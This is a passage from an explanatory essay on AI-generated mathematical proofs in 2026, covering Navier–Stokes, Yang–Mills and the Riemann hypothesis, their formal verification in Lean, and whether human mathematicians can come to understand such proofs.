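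Bastounis and his colleagues also found that the 166-page written proof doesn't match the formal one. In one place, the written version uses four extra derivatives (rates of change) to control a quantity, while the Lean version needs five. In another, the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments. The researchers say the Lean check is no evidence that the written proof is right, but they don't claim that the proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

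In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. Buzzard notes that three without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, he counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. As of mid-November nobody had systematically run all of Buzzard's checks on the release, though he had no reason to expect failures.

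One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the geometry of shapes defined by equations. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, the result has helped the number theorist Dong-ryul Kim avoid some technical difficulties in his own research. But the proof hasn't been checked yet, and Kim doesn't know whether anyone understands it.

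On 26 October OpenAI announced more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. The company had not released the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists checked that the Lean code corresponds to the problem and says it is satisfied. The committee adds that its members "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

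The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis implies that the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he held back a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages because he considered it unreadable.

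Checking the Lean proof took about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The communities end by saying they look forward to work that will explain the new ideas.

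Alpöge can explain parts of the proof. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved a similar claim in a simpler branch of mathematics, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude supplied and says his description of them may make no sense. So people have an outline of the proof, but nobody can yet defend all of it.

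### Difficulty, length and volume

Length explains only part of the trouble. The table again assumes a person reads a page every five minutes of the working day.

| Proof | Length in pages | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 166 | under 2 working days |
| Yang–Mills | 1,147 | 12 working days |
| Riemann hypothesis (machine draft) | more than 250,000 | more than 10 years |
| Pythagorean triples | about 100 billion | about 4 million years |

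Difficult mathematics is slow to read, but the Navier–Stokes proof is short enough for a specialist to study every page. Mathematicians struggle with it partly because of how the AI wrote it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University tells NPR that the paper doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or explain how the ideas fit together. He thinks it could still help the field after serious rewriting.

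IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reports that specialists have begun to work out how the proof works. Several of them, including Gonzalo Cao-Labora, believe it doesn't follow the method of two Spanish mathematicians, although OpenAI's account had suggested it did. If they are right, OpenAI published the proof before it knew what its model had done.

IT之家 reports that mathematicians expect to need years just to absorb the 722 papers in the October release. That number would not normally overwhelm a field that publishes more than 100,000 papers a year, but these papers came without an author, who can usually answer questions, say which parts matter and give a talk about the work.

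### Whether people will catch up

A formal proof can be a starting point for understanding, since people can change a step and see at once whether the rest still works. In 2020 Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, asked for a formal check of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved, because he still had small doubts about it. According to Lean (2026), Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof and simplified it without fully understanding it. Scholze said that the proof assistant Lean had helped the team find its way through the "thick jungle" of the argument.

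Machine-written proofs may also contain a lot of padding. Hales reports that pruning cut one proof, on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. The results of 2026 also build on human work. According to Mint, the Yang–Mills proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed it by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof was within human ability, but the field had too few people to finish it.

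Andrew Sutherland, who ran many of the checks on the Riemann proof, says mathematicians have years ahead of them to study it (Eisenstadt and Metz, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*).

On the other view, machines will produce proofs faster than people can absorb them, and the backlog will never clear. Suppose a specialist needs six months to understand one manuscript. The October release would then take about 360 person-years, which a few hundred people could finish in a year or two. If companies released that many manuscripts every month, keeping up would take about 4,300 mathematicians working full time, and each doubling of output would double that number. AI could help by writing better explanations, but people would still need time to read them.

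This could happen even if people could understand every proof. They would have to choose which ones to study, as they already do with human papers, and some important ideas might wait for decades. So a growing backlog would not show that any proof was beyond human minds, though it could still do harm. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. Thurston's experience suggests that people may also leave a field if they expect machines to finish it before they can catch up.

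Ted Chiang describes where this might lead in a short story from 2000, now known as "The Evolution of Human Science." The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. People with enhanced minds, called "metahumans," make all the discoveries and share them in a form that ordinary humans can't take in. Human scientists spend their time interpreting translations of metahuman papers and taking apart metahuman inventions to see how they work. The editorial argues that this work is still worth doing, partly because humans might find uses for the discoveries that the metahumans overlooked.

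Kim is in a slightly similar position, since he can use a result whose proof he may never follow. But Chiang's scientists face real limits on what they can understand. Mathematicians in 2026 have the complete code for many of the proofs, have had only weeks or months to study it, and can ask the machines to explain it again.

### What would settle it

Alpöge says he intends to understand the Riemann proof and write it up properly. If he or others can reduce its 250,000 pages to a few hundred that specialists can teach, that would show that most of the length came from how the machine wrote the proof. For some years, failure to shorten it would be only weak evidence that the proof has to be so long.

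A fairer test would choose proofs at random rather than pick ones that look easy to explain. Mathematicians could draw 40 formally checked proofs from the October release and give each to a small team, which would have two years to shorten and rewrite it with help from AI. Other specialists would then read only the team's version and, without a computer, say which small changes to the theorem would break the proof and adapt the argument to a new case. If they could do this for nearly all 40, the main obstacle to understanding such proofs would be a shortage of people and time.

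If they failed on some of the proofs, researchers could give those to an AI model that had not produced them and test whether it could adapt them to new theorems with much less computation than it needed without them. If it couldn't adapt a proof, that proof might be like the one for 7,825, a long list of failed cases with nothing more to understand. If it could, and people still could not after years of teaching and rewriting the proof, that would be good evidence that the machine understood something people could only check.
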